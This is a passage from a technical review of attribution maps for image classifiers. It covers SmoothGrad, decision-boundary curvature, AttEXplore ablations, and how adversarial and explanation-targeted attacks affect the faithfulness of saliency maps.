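The ripple is part of the model, so removing its effect from the attribution map needs a justification. Wang and colleagues prove in "Smoothed Geometry" that SmoothGrad, with enough samples, gives exactly the saliency map of a smoothed model. This model's output at each point is the original model's average output when Gaussian noise is added to the input. How well a SmoothGrad map explains the original model therefore depends on how closely the two models agree.

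In the ripple example, the blurred model is almost exactly $f = a$. It predicts a different class from the original model only where $a$ is within 0.02 of zero. Elsewhere, changing $b$ alone cannot flip the decision, and a map that ignores $b$ is the better explanation. But at $a = 0.01$ and $b = -0.008$, the score is about −0.004, and setting $b$ to zero would raise it to 0.01 and flip the prediction. The plain gradient in $b$ is about 1.4 there, while the smoothed gradient is practically zero, so smoothing hides a feature that the prediction depends on.

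Real networks may resemble this second case more than the example suggests. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, averaged ResNet-34's gradient over 1,000 noisy copies of an image. They split the plain gradient into a part along this average and a part perpendicular to it. A small change to the image in either direction made ResNet-34 misclassify it. Moving the image along the average also changed the prediction of DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, but even a large change in the perpendicular direction did not.

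Averaging therefore kept the part of the gradient that the two networks share and removed a part specific to ResNet-34. This helps an attacker, but the removed part could change ResNet-34's own decision, so a faithful account of how ResNet-34 responds to small changes should include it. The plot covers only one image, but it fits the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks rely on fragile patterns people cannot see.

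Which map is more faithful depends partly on the size of the changes it is meant to explain. A plain gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input. The insertion and deletion tests make large changes, such as turning a pixel black, and a small ripple has little effect on the result. In the ripple example, both tests would favour the smoothed map, because removing $a$ usually matters far more than removing $b$. A smoothed map's good score on these tests is therefore evidence that it is faithful to large changes, except for any part of the score that comes from the map being coarse.

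Researchers have not settled how much of the noise in real saliency maps is meaningful. *SmoothGrad* (2017), which introduced the method of the same name, conjectures that noisy maps come from noisy gradients, and allows that noise might affect some textures more than others. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether this noise encodes real features of the model or reflects a limitation of the attribution method. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes SmoothGrad's attributions as clearer but slightly less precise locally than the plain gradient's.

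### Smoothing as a common cause

If averaging gradients improves both transfer and attribution maps, the two could improve together without either causing the other. Zhu and colleagues, who conclude that transferability improves attribution, would then have mistaken a side effect of the averaging for a cause.

Smoothing helps transfer. Wu and colleagues compared an ordinary iterative attack with one that averages the gradients from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, and gave both attacks 100 gradients per image. Averaging raised the success rate from 50.1% to 80.6% for examples made on DenseNet-121 and tested on ResNet-152, and from 24.1% to 49.2% for examples made on VGG-13 and tested on DenseNet-121. The averaged gradient also had a higher cosine similarity with the other model's gradient, and the similarity rose steadily with the number of copies. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability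 by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) also reports better transfer for an attack that seeks flat regions of the loss, although its plots of the loss surface cover only two images.

Wu and colleagues took their averaging formula from SmoothGrad, so the same operation is used for both attacks and attribution. Its benefit for attribution is harder to measure. In the AttEXplore paper, SmoothGrad's insertion score on Inception-v3 is worse than the saliency map's (0.301 against 0.397), but its deletion score is better (0.023 against 0.042). In the AttEXplore++ paper, SmoothGrad beats the saliency map on both scores. The saliency map's score changed most between the papers, so neither comparison isolates the effect of smoothing.

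If there were a common cause, similar amounts of noise would probably also be best for transfer and for attribution. Wu and colleagues found that transfer peaks at a noise standard deviation of about 15 on the 255-point scale for ResNet-18 and about 20 for DenseNet-161. Less noise leaves too much of the irregularity, and more noise moves the average too far from the gradient at the image. AttEXplore's insertion score on Inception-v3 rises slowly without peaking, from 0.4637 at a noise level of 8 to 0.4732 at 48, the largest level in the published tests. This comparison doesn't support the common-cause explanation, though it is loose because AttEXplore also changes frequencies and uses different models.

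### Testing the explanation on AttEXplore

AttEXplore's ablations test this better because they vary the number of variants separately from the number of steps. If averaging within each step were the main source of improvement, using one variant instead of 20 should remove most of it. Each cell gives the insertion score, then the deletion score. The plain-gradient row is the "NoAttack" version, and the other rows all use a noise level of 16.

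| Setting | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.3959 / 0.0422 | 0.2584 / 0.0457 | 0.2121 / 0.0312 |
| 1 step, 20 variants | 0.4236 / 0.0281 | 0.3469 / 0.0249 | 0.2645 / 0.0195 |
| 10 steps, 1 variant | 0.4536 / 0.0282 | 0.3841 / 0.0262 | 0.2915 / 0.0190 |
| 10 steps, 20 variants | 0.4644 / 0.0313 | 0.4022 / 0.0309 | 0.3096 / 0.0237 |
| 10 steps, 60 variants | 0.4679 / 0.0335 | 0.4037 / 0.0340 | 0.3107 / 0.0249 |

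Averaging over variants within a step explains little of AttEXplore's success. With a single variant per step, there is nothing to average, yet AttEXplore keeps 81% to 87% of its insertion gain over the plain gradient. Adding variants raises the insertion score slightly and worsens the deletion score on all three networks. Zhu and colleagues treat the rise in both scores as an improvement, but a higher deletion score is worse.

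The width of the pixel noise also matters little. At a noise level of 1 out of 255, too faint to see, AttEXplore scores 0.459 on Inception-v3, compared with 0.4644 at the level of 16 used in the table. In the ripple example, noise much narrower than the ripple would do almost nothing. But AttEXplore's random frequency factors still alter every variant, and they may cause most of the smoothing.

#### Random draws across steps

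AttEXplore draws new random variants at each of its ten steps, so even with one variant per step, the finished map combines gradients from ten altered images. According to the published equations, it adds up the absolute values of these gradients, so opposite signs at different steps do not cancel.

This would not remove a ripple. In the two-feature example with one wide random draw per step, the absolute gradient in $b$ averages about 1.27, and $b$ still outranks $a$. If single-variant AttEXplore works by removing ripples, some other part of the method must make gradients of opposite sign cancel.

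Momentum, which appears in AttEXplore's settings but not in its equations, could do this because it keeps a running total of signed gradients. The total for $a$ would grow by 1 at each step, while the total for $b$ would drift up and down. If we ignore normalisation, $b$'s score after ten steps would be a little under half of $a$'s.

Momentum adds little to an ordinary attack's insertion score on Inception-v3, but it could have a larger effect when combined with random variants, because they have more random variation for momentum to cancel. Wu and colleagues found that momentum and averaging complement each other in transfer attacks. From ResNet-18 to DenseNet-121, momentum alone succeeded 65.6% of the time, averaging alone 73.1%, and the two together 86.5%.

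The one-step result limits how much signed averaging can explain. With one step, AttEXplore averages 20 signed gradients around the original image, momentum has no effect, and the insertion score on Inception-v3 is 0.4236. Two steps with 20 variants each raise the score to 0.4488. Ten steps with one variant each score 0.4536, with half as many gradients as the one-step run.

Something that happens over several steps must therefore matter. Moving the image may reveal gradients that are obscured at the starting point because the network is very confident there, adding up absolute values may identify pixels with consistently large effects, or momentum may contribute. The published ablations do not separate these possibilities. Researchers could separate them by running ten random draws at the original image without moving it, and ten steps along the attack path without momentum.

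### Adversarial training and curvature

In the AttEXplore++ paper, Zhu and colleagues write that adversarial training can make a decision boundary rough because the training samples are far from it. Adversarial training usually means training a network on adversarial examples so that it resists attacks, and the evidence suggests that this makes the boundary smoother. But the remark may be about something else, because the same passage uses "training" adversarial examples to mean making them.

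Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took normally trained ResNet-18 networks and trained them further on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10 on SVHN. The curvature of the loss, measured at 100 test images per dataset, fell sharply on both. Cross-sections of the decision boundaries also looked flatter, and the boundaries were farther from the images.

Penalising curvature directly, without adversarial examples, tests whether low curvature helps to cause robustness. Under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, a normally trained ResNet-18 classified 0.0% of images correctly, compared with 36.3% for a network trained with the curvature penalty and 43.7% for an adversarially trained network. Reducing curvature thus produced most of the robustness that adversarial training did. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that adversarial training reduces normalised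 curvature by more than three orders of magnitude compared with ordinary training.

Curvature affects attribution because it can make the gradient at the image differ greatly from the gradient at the boundary. Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at the image and has to rise by 1 to reach the boundary. With no curvature, the boundary is at a distance of 1 and the slope there is still 1. With a curvature of 4, the boundary is at a distance of 0.5 and the slope there is 3. A saliency map at the image would then understate the effect of this direction at the boundary by a factor of three. When the image has many pixels, the gradient's direction can also change.

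In the BIG paper, Wang and colleagues turn this into a general bound. Suppose the saliency map $g$ changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance around an image $x$. If $x'$ is the nearest boundary point and $n$ is the gradient there, which is perpendicular to the boundary, then

$$\lVert n - g(x)\rVert \le \lambda\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

A smooth model has a small $\lambda$, so its ordinary saliency map should be close to its boundary-based saliency map. The measurements below are for ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet.

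| Training | Average distance to the boundary | Average difference between the two maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.548 | 8.48 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget of 3 | 2.617 | 0.41 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 per pixel | 2.058 | 2.25 |
| Adversarial, 8/255 per pixel | 1.949 | 1.61 |

The robust networks' gradients change much less on the way to the boundary, even though the boundary is about four or five times as far away. But the change is measured as the raw distance between the maps, with no stated correction for the size of the gradients. If adversarial training only divided every gradient by ten, this distance would also fall tenfold, while the angle between the maps would stay the same. Smaller gradients therefore probably account for some of the improvement.

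The attack results of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues avoid this problem because sign-step attacks don't depend on the gradient's size. With pixel changes of up to 4 out of 255, the original CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After adversarial fine-tuning, it was 61.0% and 56.9%. On the fine-tuned network, attacks using only the gradient at the original image succeeded nearly as often as attacks that recomputed the gradient at each step. This supports the view that robust networks' gradients are more consistent in direction as well as smaller.

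Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that smoothing an ordinary network has a similar effect. On 500 images, SmoothGrad maps came closer to those computed at the boundary as the noise increased. However, this was the smoothed classifier's boundary, and both maps used smoothed gradients, so the experiment shows that the smoothed model is consistent with itself, not that SmoothGrad reveals the original network's boundary. Averaging also shrinks the gradients, which reduces the raw distance between the maps.

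*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that stronger adversarial training makes a substitute model smoother but its gradients less similar to those of other models. As the training gets stronger, attacks transfer better at first and then worse, which the paper tentatively attributes to this tradeoff. How well a substitute's attribution map explains the target depends on how similar their gradients are, so a very robust substitute could give clean-looking maps that explain an ordinary target poorly.

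Adversarially trained networks could also test the overfitting argument directly, because their decision boundaries are smoother. If white-box maps are less faithful because they follow accidental features of a rough boundary, AttEXplore's advantage over PGD should shrink on these networks. If the advantage stayed the same, roughness would be an unlikely explanation for it. The AttEXplore and AttEXplore++ papers report no results for adversarially trained networks.

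## Attribution maps of images that have been attacked

So far, we have used attacks to explain ordinary photographs. If someone attacks the image before the target model receives it, a substitute model can affect the target's attribution map only through the changed pixels. But on a model with high curvature, even small changes can alter the gradients a lot.

### Changed maps and unfaithful maps

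An attribution map can change after an attack and still be faithful. If the attack makes the target model call a monkey a fish, the map should usually change too, because it now explains "fish" instead of "monkey". Similarity to the clean image's map is therefore the wrong test of faithfulness when the prediction has changed.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove that some maps have to change. Let $I(x,c)$ be a map for class $c$ whose entries add up to the class score $f_c(x)$. An attack turns $x$, which the model assigns to class $y$, into $x'$, which it assigns to $y'$. Then

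$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert I(x,y)-I(x',y)\rVert_1+\lVert I(x,y')-I(x',y')\rVert_1\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x)-f_{y'}(x)\big).$$

Suppose the scores are 5 for "monkey" and 1 for "fish" on the clean image, and 2.9 and 3.1 after the attack. Each class score has moved by 2.1, so the entries of each map must change by at least 2.1 in total. The bound of 2 holds for any successful attack, however small the perturbation.

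A comparison of attribution maps before and after an attack has to include the maps for both the true class and the new class that the model predicts after the attack. Boopathy and colleagues designed attacks that changed the prediction while keeping the maps similar. This seemed easy when they compared only the maps for the true class, but in one example the map for the new class changed more under such an attack than under an ordinary PGD attack.

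The theorem concerns the size of the entries, not their order. Every entry of the "monkey" map could shrink by the same proportion, which would leave the ranking of pixels and the normalised heatmap unchanged. The theorem also doesn't cover maps such as BIG's, because each image has its own baseline on the decision boundary, so the baseline scores no longer cancel.

An attribution map can look the same after a successful attack without being wrong. *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019) shows similar saliency maps for a correctly classified red-winged blackbird and its misclassified adversarial version, and treats this as a weakness of saliency maps. But if the model used the same part of the bird for both labels, the maps should highlight the same pixels. They would still do little to explain why the label changed.

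An attribution map can change greatly without being wrong, even when the prediction stays the same. In the ripple example, $f = a + 0.02\sin(100b)$, moving $b$ from 0 to about 0.016 changes the output by only 0.02, but the gradient in $b$ falls from 2 to 0. The saliency map ranks $b$ first before the move and last after it, and both maps correctly describe the effect of tiny changes to the input.

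Stability can also conflict with other goals for an explanation. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can be both continuous and recourse sensitive, which roughly means pointing towards a change that would get the user a better decision. Suppose a model accepts applicants whose single feature is below −1 or above 1, and an applicant can change it by at most 1.2. Someone at −0.5 has to move down, and someone at 0.5 has to move up. A continuous attribution would have to pass through zero somewhere between them, where it would give no direction.

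### Scoring the map of an attacked image

A better test inserts or deletes the attacked image's pixels in the order the map ranks them and measures the target model's confidence in the class it now predicts. This differs from the usual insertion and deletion tests. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025), for instance, normally uses the class the model predicts for the clean image. For the monkey image that the model now classifies as a fish, this would measure how well the map finds the remaining evidence for "monkey". *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes only correctly classified images in its extended faithfulness evaluation, which excludes every successful adversarial example.

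Some studies explain the wrong prediction. *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021) shows maps for both the correct class and the wrongly predicted one. In *Saliency Methods for Explaining Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Gu and Tresp try to explain the wrong prediction with an enhanced version of guided backpropagation. Other researchers had criticised the original method for merely recovering part of the image.

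Adversarial perturbations are often fragile, which makes attribution maps harder to score. Blurring an attacked image can remove much of the perturbation, so in an insertion test that starts from a blurred copy, the model may initially predict the original class, such as "monkey". Blackening a few pixels can also break the attack and give every map a low deletion score. Researchers should therefore compare each map with a random ranking on the same attacked image.

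An experimenter who has the clean image can also restore its pixels one group at a time. This tests which changes caused the misclassification, rather than why the model now predicts "fish". For example, let $f = 2a + b - 4$ be the "fish" score minus the "monkey" score. The clean image has $a = 1$ and $b = 1$, so $f = -1$. The attack raises $a$ to 1.2 and $b$ to 2, so $f = 0.4$. With a black baseline, the attributions are 2.4 for $a$ and 2 for $b$. With the clean image as the baseline, they are 0.4 and 1. Both maps describe the model exactly, but they rank $a$ and $b$ in opposite orders.

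When an attack leaves the prediction unchanged, it is useful to compare how well the clean image's map and the new map identify the important pixels of the perturbed image. If the clean image's map does better, the attack has probably made the new map less faithful. If the new map does better, the model's behaviour has changed along with the map. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* warns that an insertion score can stay high even when the internal features behind a prediction have changed, so neither result would fully show what happened inside the network.

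### Whether the source of the example matters

An attack that stops as soon as the label changes can leave the image just past the target model's decision boundary. Suppose the model has only two classes and gives "fish" a probability of 51% and "monkey" 49%. The gradients of the two probabilities are equal and opposite, so a saliency map of absolute values is identical for both classes and cannot show which pixels support which class. MFABA may need only one step to change the label back, and its map would then add little to a saliency map.

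An image well past the boundary behaves differently. With two classes, the gradient of the predicted class's probability $p$ is

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)(\nabla z_{\text{fish}}-\nabla z_{\text{monkey}}),$$

where $z$ is a class score before softmax. The factor $p(1-p)$ is about 0.25 when $p$ is 51% and only 0.001 when it is 99.9%. This factor changes the size of a map without changing its ranking, but the score gradients themselves may also differ between the two images.

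The target model's confidence also affects the faithfulness scores. If the model is only 51% confident in "fish" on the full attacked image, even a very good map will usually have an insertion score below about 0.51. A map of a more confident misclassification can score much higher without being more faithful.

White-box examples can lie farther from the target's decision boundary than transferred ones. A white-box attack with a fixed number of steps often goes far past the boundary, while a transferred example may barely cross it or not cross it at all. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that untargeted attacks transfer better when the adversarial class leads the next class by a larger margin on the substitute model. That margin does not measure how far past the target's boundary the example lies.

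Transferred examples can easily fail to change the target model's prediction. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) attacked a standard ResNet and passed the images to two models with biologically inspired processing. At a perturbation size of 0.005, these models still classified 93% and 89% of the images correctly. At 0.5, their accuracy fell to 18% and 26%. Direct white-box attacks consistently lowered accuracy more. If a transferred image doesn't change the prediction, its attribution map should still explain the original class, so averaging its score with those of successful attacks would mix two different cases.

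The choice of substitute model can also affect what the perturbation contains. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds, using integrated gradients, that ordinarily trained substitutes rely on localised features and adversarially trained ones on more general features. It argues that this is why perturbations from adversarially trained substitutes work against a wider range of targets. If so, a faithful map on the target might highlight broader regions when the attacker used an adversarially trained substitute, but the paper's comparison does not test this.

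No published study seems to have directly compared the faithfulness of attribution maps for transferred and white-box examples. A fair comparison would use the same original images and match the attacked versions by the target model's confidence. Otherwise, a difference in scores could come from the examples' distance to the decision boundary instead of the source of the attack.

### Attacks aimed at the explanation

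Some attacks try to change the attribution map without changing the prediction. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) describes an early demonstration by Ghorbani and colleagues, who changed images imperceptibly and moved their saliency, DeepLIFT and integrated-gradients maps onto features that people would not consider important. The predicted labels stayed the same. Such an attack moves the image along the decision boundary instead of across it. A later attack by Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) also kept the model's outputs close to their original values, which makes it harder to explain the new map by a change in confidence.

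#### Transfer between explanation methods

In "Smoothed Geometry", Wang and colleagues tested whether a perturbation aimed at one kind of attribution map transfers to other kinds of map on the same network. They attacked the saliency maps of 200 ImageNet images on an ordinary ResNet-50. The perturbations also changed the integrated-gradients maps, more than they changed the maps from SmoothGrad or from uniform gradient, a similar method that averages over uniform noise.

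Integrated gradients can be vulnerable because perturbing the image also moves the whole line from the baseline to the image. If the original and perturbed images lie on opposite sides of a ridge in the model's output, the gradients along the two lines can be quite different. Averaging over noisy copies of the image includes gradients from both sides of the ridge.

The methods rank in a similar order on ImageNet when each is attacked directly. Wang and colleagues measure the cosine distance between the original and perturbed maps at four attack sizes and report the area under the curve. Dividing that area by the width of the range of attack sizes gives average distances of about 0.31 for saliency maps, 0.25 for integrated gradients, 0.16 for SmoothGrad and 0.14 for uniform gradient. On the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, the four averages are between 0.18 and 0.24, so smoothing helps little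 there.

They also prove that a SmoothGrad map changes by at most $2F/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance between inputs, where $F$ is the largest absolute output and $\sigma$ is the noise level. For a probability output and $\sigma = 0.2$, this is 50. Changing every value of a 224-by-224 colour image by 4 out of 255 moves the image by about 6 units, so the bound on the map's change is about 300. But the smoothed gradient's length is at most about 4, so the bound is too loose to be useful at this scale. The experiments are better evidence that smoothing stabilises maps, but they measure stability, not faithfulness.

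#### Transfer between models

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) shows that replacing words with synonyms can change the explanations of text classifiers. In a news item about a military base in Romania, the correlation between the word scores before and after the replacements was −0.07, although the model's confidence in the correct class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. The paper reports that such replacements remain effective when the attacker knows neither the target model nor the explanation method. It regards a large change in the explanation as a failure of faithfulness because the inputs and outputs are similar, but the ripple example shows that this assumption does not always hold.

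Attacks can also transfer between models when explanations are based on concepts such as "striped" instead of pixels. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) generated perturbations on InceptionV1 and tested them on MobileNetV2 and a Vision Transformer. The importance of stripes for recognising zebras fell significantly at every layer tested except one block of the transformer. Concept-based explanations are not attribution maps, but the result suggests that attacks on explanations can exploit features that different architectures share.

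*Manipulating the Mind's Eye* (Zheng, Li and Liu, 2026) presents A-SAGE, a method that attacks the prediction and the explanation together. It spreads out a transformer's attention and shifts relevance from the important parts of the image to the background. Zheng, Li and Liu tested it on 1,000 ImageNet images that all the models had classified correctly, with pixel changes of up to 16 out of 255. They used CaiT-S, a transformer, as the substitute model and measured how often the attack changed the prediction.

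| Model tested | MIM | A-SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| CaiT-S (attacked directly) | 97.8% | 100% |
| DeiT-B (transformer) | 48.9% | 91.2% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 14.8% | 79.4% |
| Mixer-B (no attention or convolution) | 28.2% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 34.8% | 49.7% |

A-SAGE's advantage depends on the substitute. With ViT-B as the substitute, it fooled ResNet-50 only 21.6% of the time, compared with 35.0% for MIM. In a separate test with a version of DeiT as the substitute, disrupting the substitute's explanation helped the misclassification transfer. Adding the two explanation terms to an attack on the prediction raised average success from 76.0% to 83.0% on transformers and from 30.6% to 39.9% on convolutional networks.

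The evidence that the false explanation transfers is much weaker. On the models that Zheng and colleagues attacked directly, the cosine similarity between the maps from before and after the attack was close to zero. For transfer, they show only example images. In one, the substitute model classifies an espresso as "eggnog" and its heatmap moves to the froth, while another transformer classifies it as "face powder" and its heatmap moves to the smooth surface of the coffee.

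Zheng and colleagues call these maps false but do not measure their faithfulness. If the perturbed froth caused the model to predict eggnog, a heatmap that highlights the froth describes the model accurately, even though it may mislead a person about what is in the cup. The attack also targets the map for the original class, and a successful misclassification would tend to change that map anyway.

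#### An attack without a substitute

*EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) tests an attack that needs only the target model's predictions and explanations, not its gradients or a substitute model. The attack faintly blends parts of an image from the class the model ranks second into the original, to change the attribution map but not the prediction. The paper compares this attack with random noise on one image from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

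They measure the change as the sum of absolute differences between the two maps, divided by the total size of the original map, so two maps of equal size with no overlap differ by 200%. The results below are for the faintest blending level and use DeepLIFT SHAP, an attribution method that compares the image with several baselines.

| Share of the second image's positive features used | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B16, attack | ViT-B16, noise |
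|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.5% | 15.1% | 25.9% | 11.0% |
| 5% | 27.2% | 29.1% | 54.2% | 23.2% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 35.4% | 71.9% | 31.5% |
| 20% | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

In all these cases, the target's confidence in its original prediction changed by less than 1.5 percentage points on average. The attack changes the transformer's map much more than noise does. On ResNet-18, noise changes the map more than the attack does at the two smallest settings, at every blending level Pesce and colleagues report. Much of the change on that network therefore reflects the map's sensitivity to any small disturbance, not to the attack in particular.

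The study does not test whether the new maps are less faithful. The attack adds features from another class, and a faithful map may reflect them even when the prediction stays the same.
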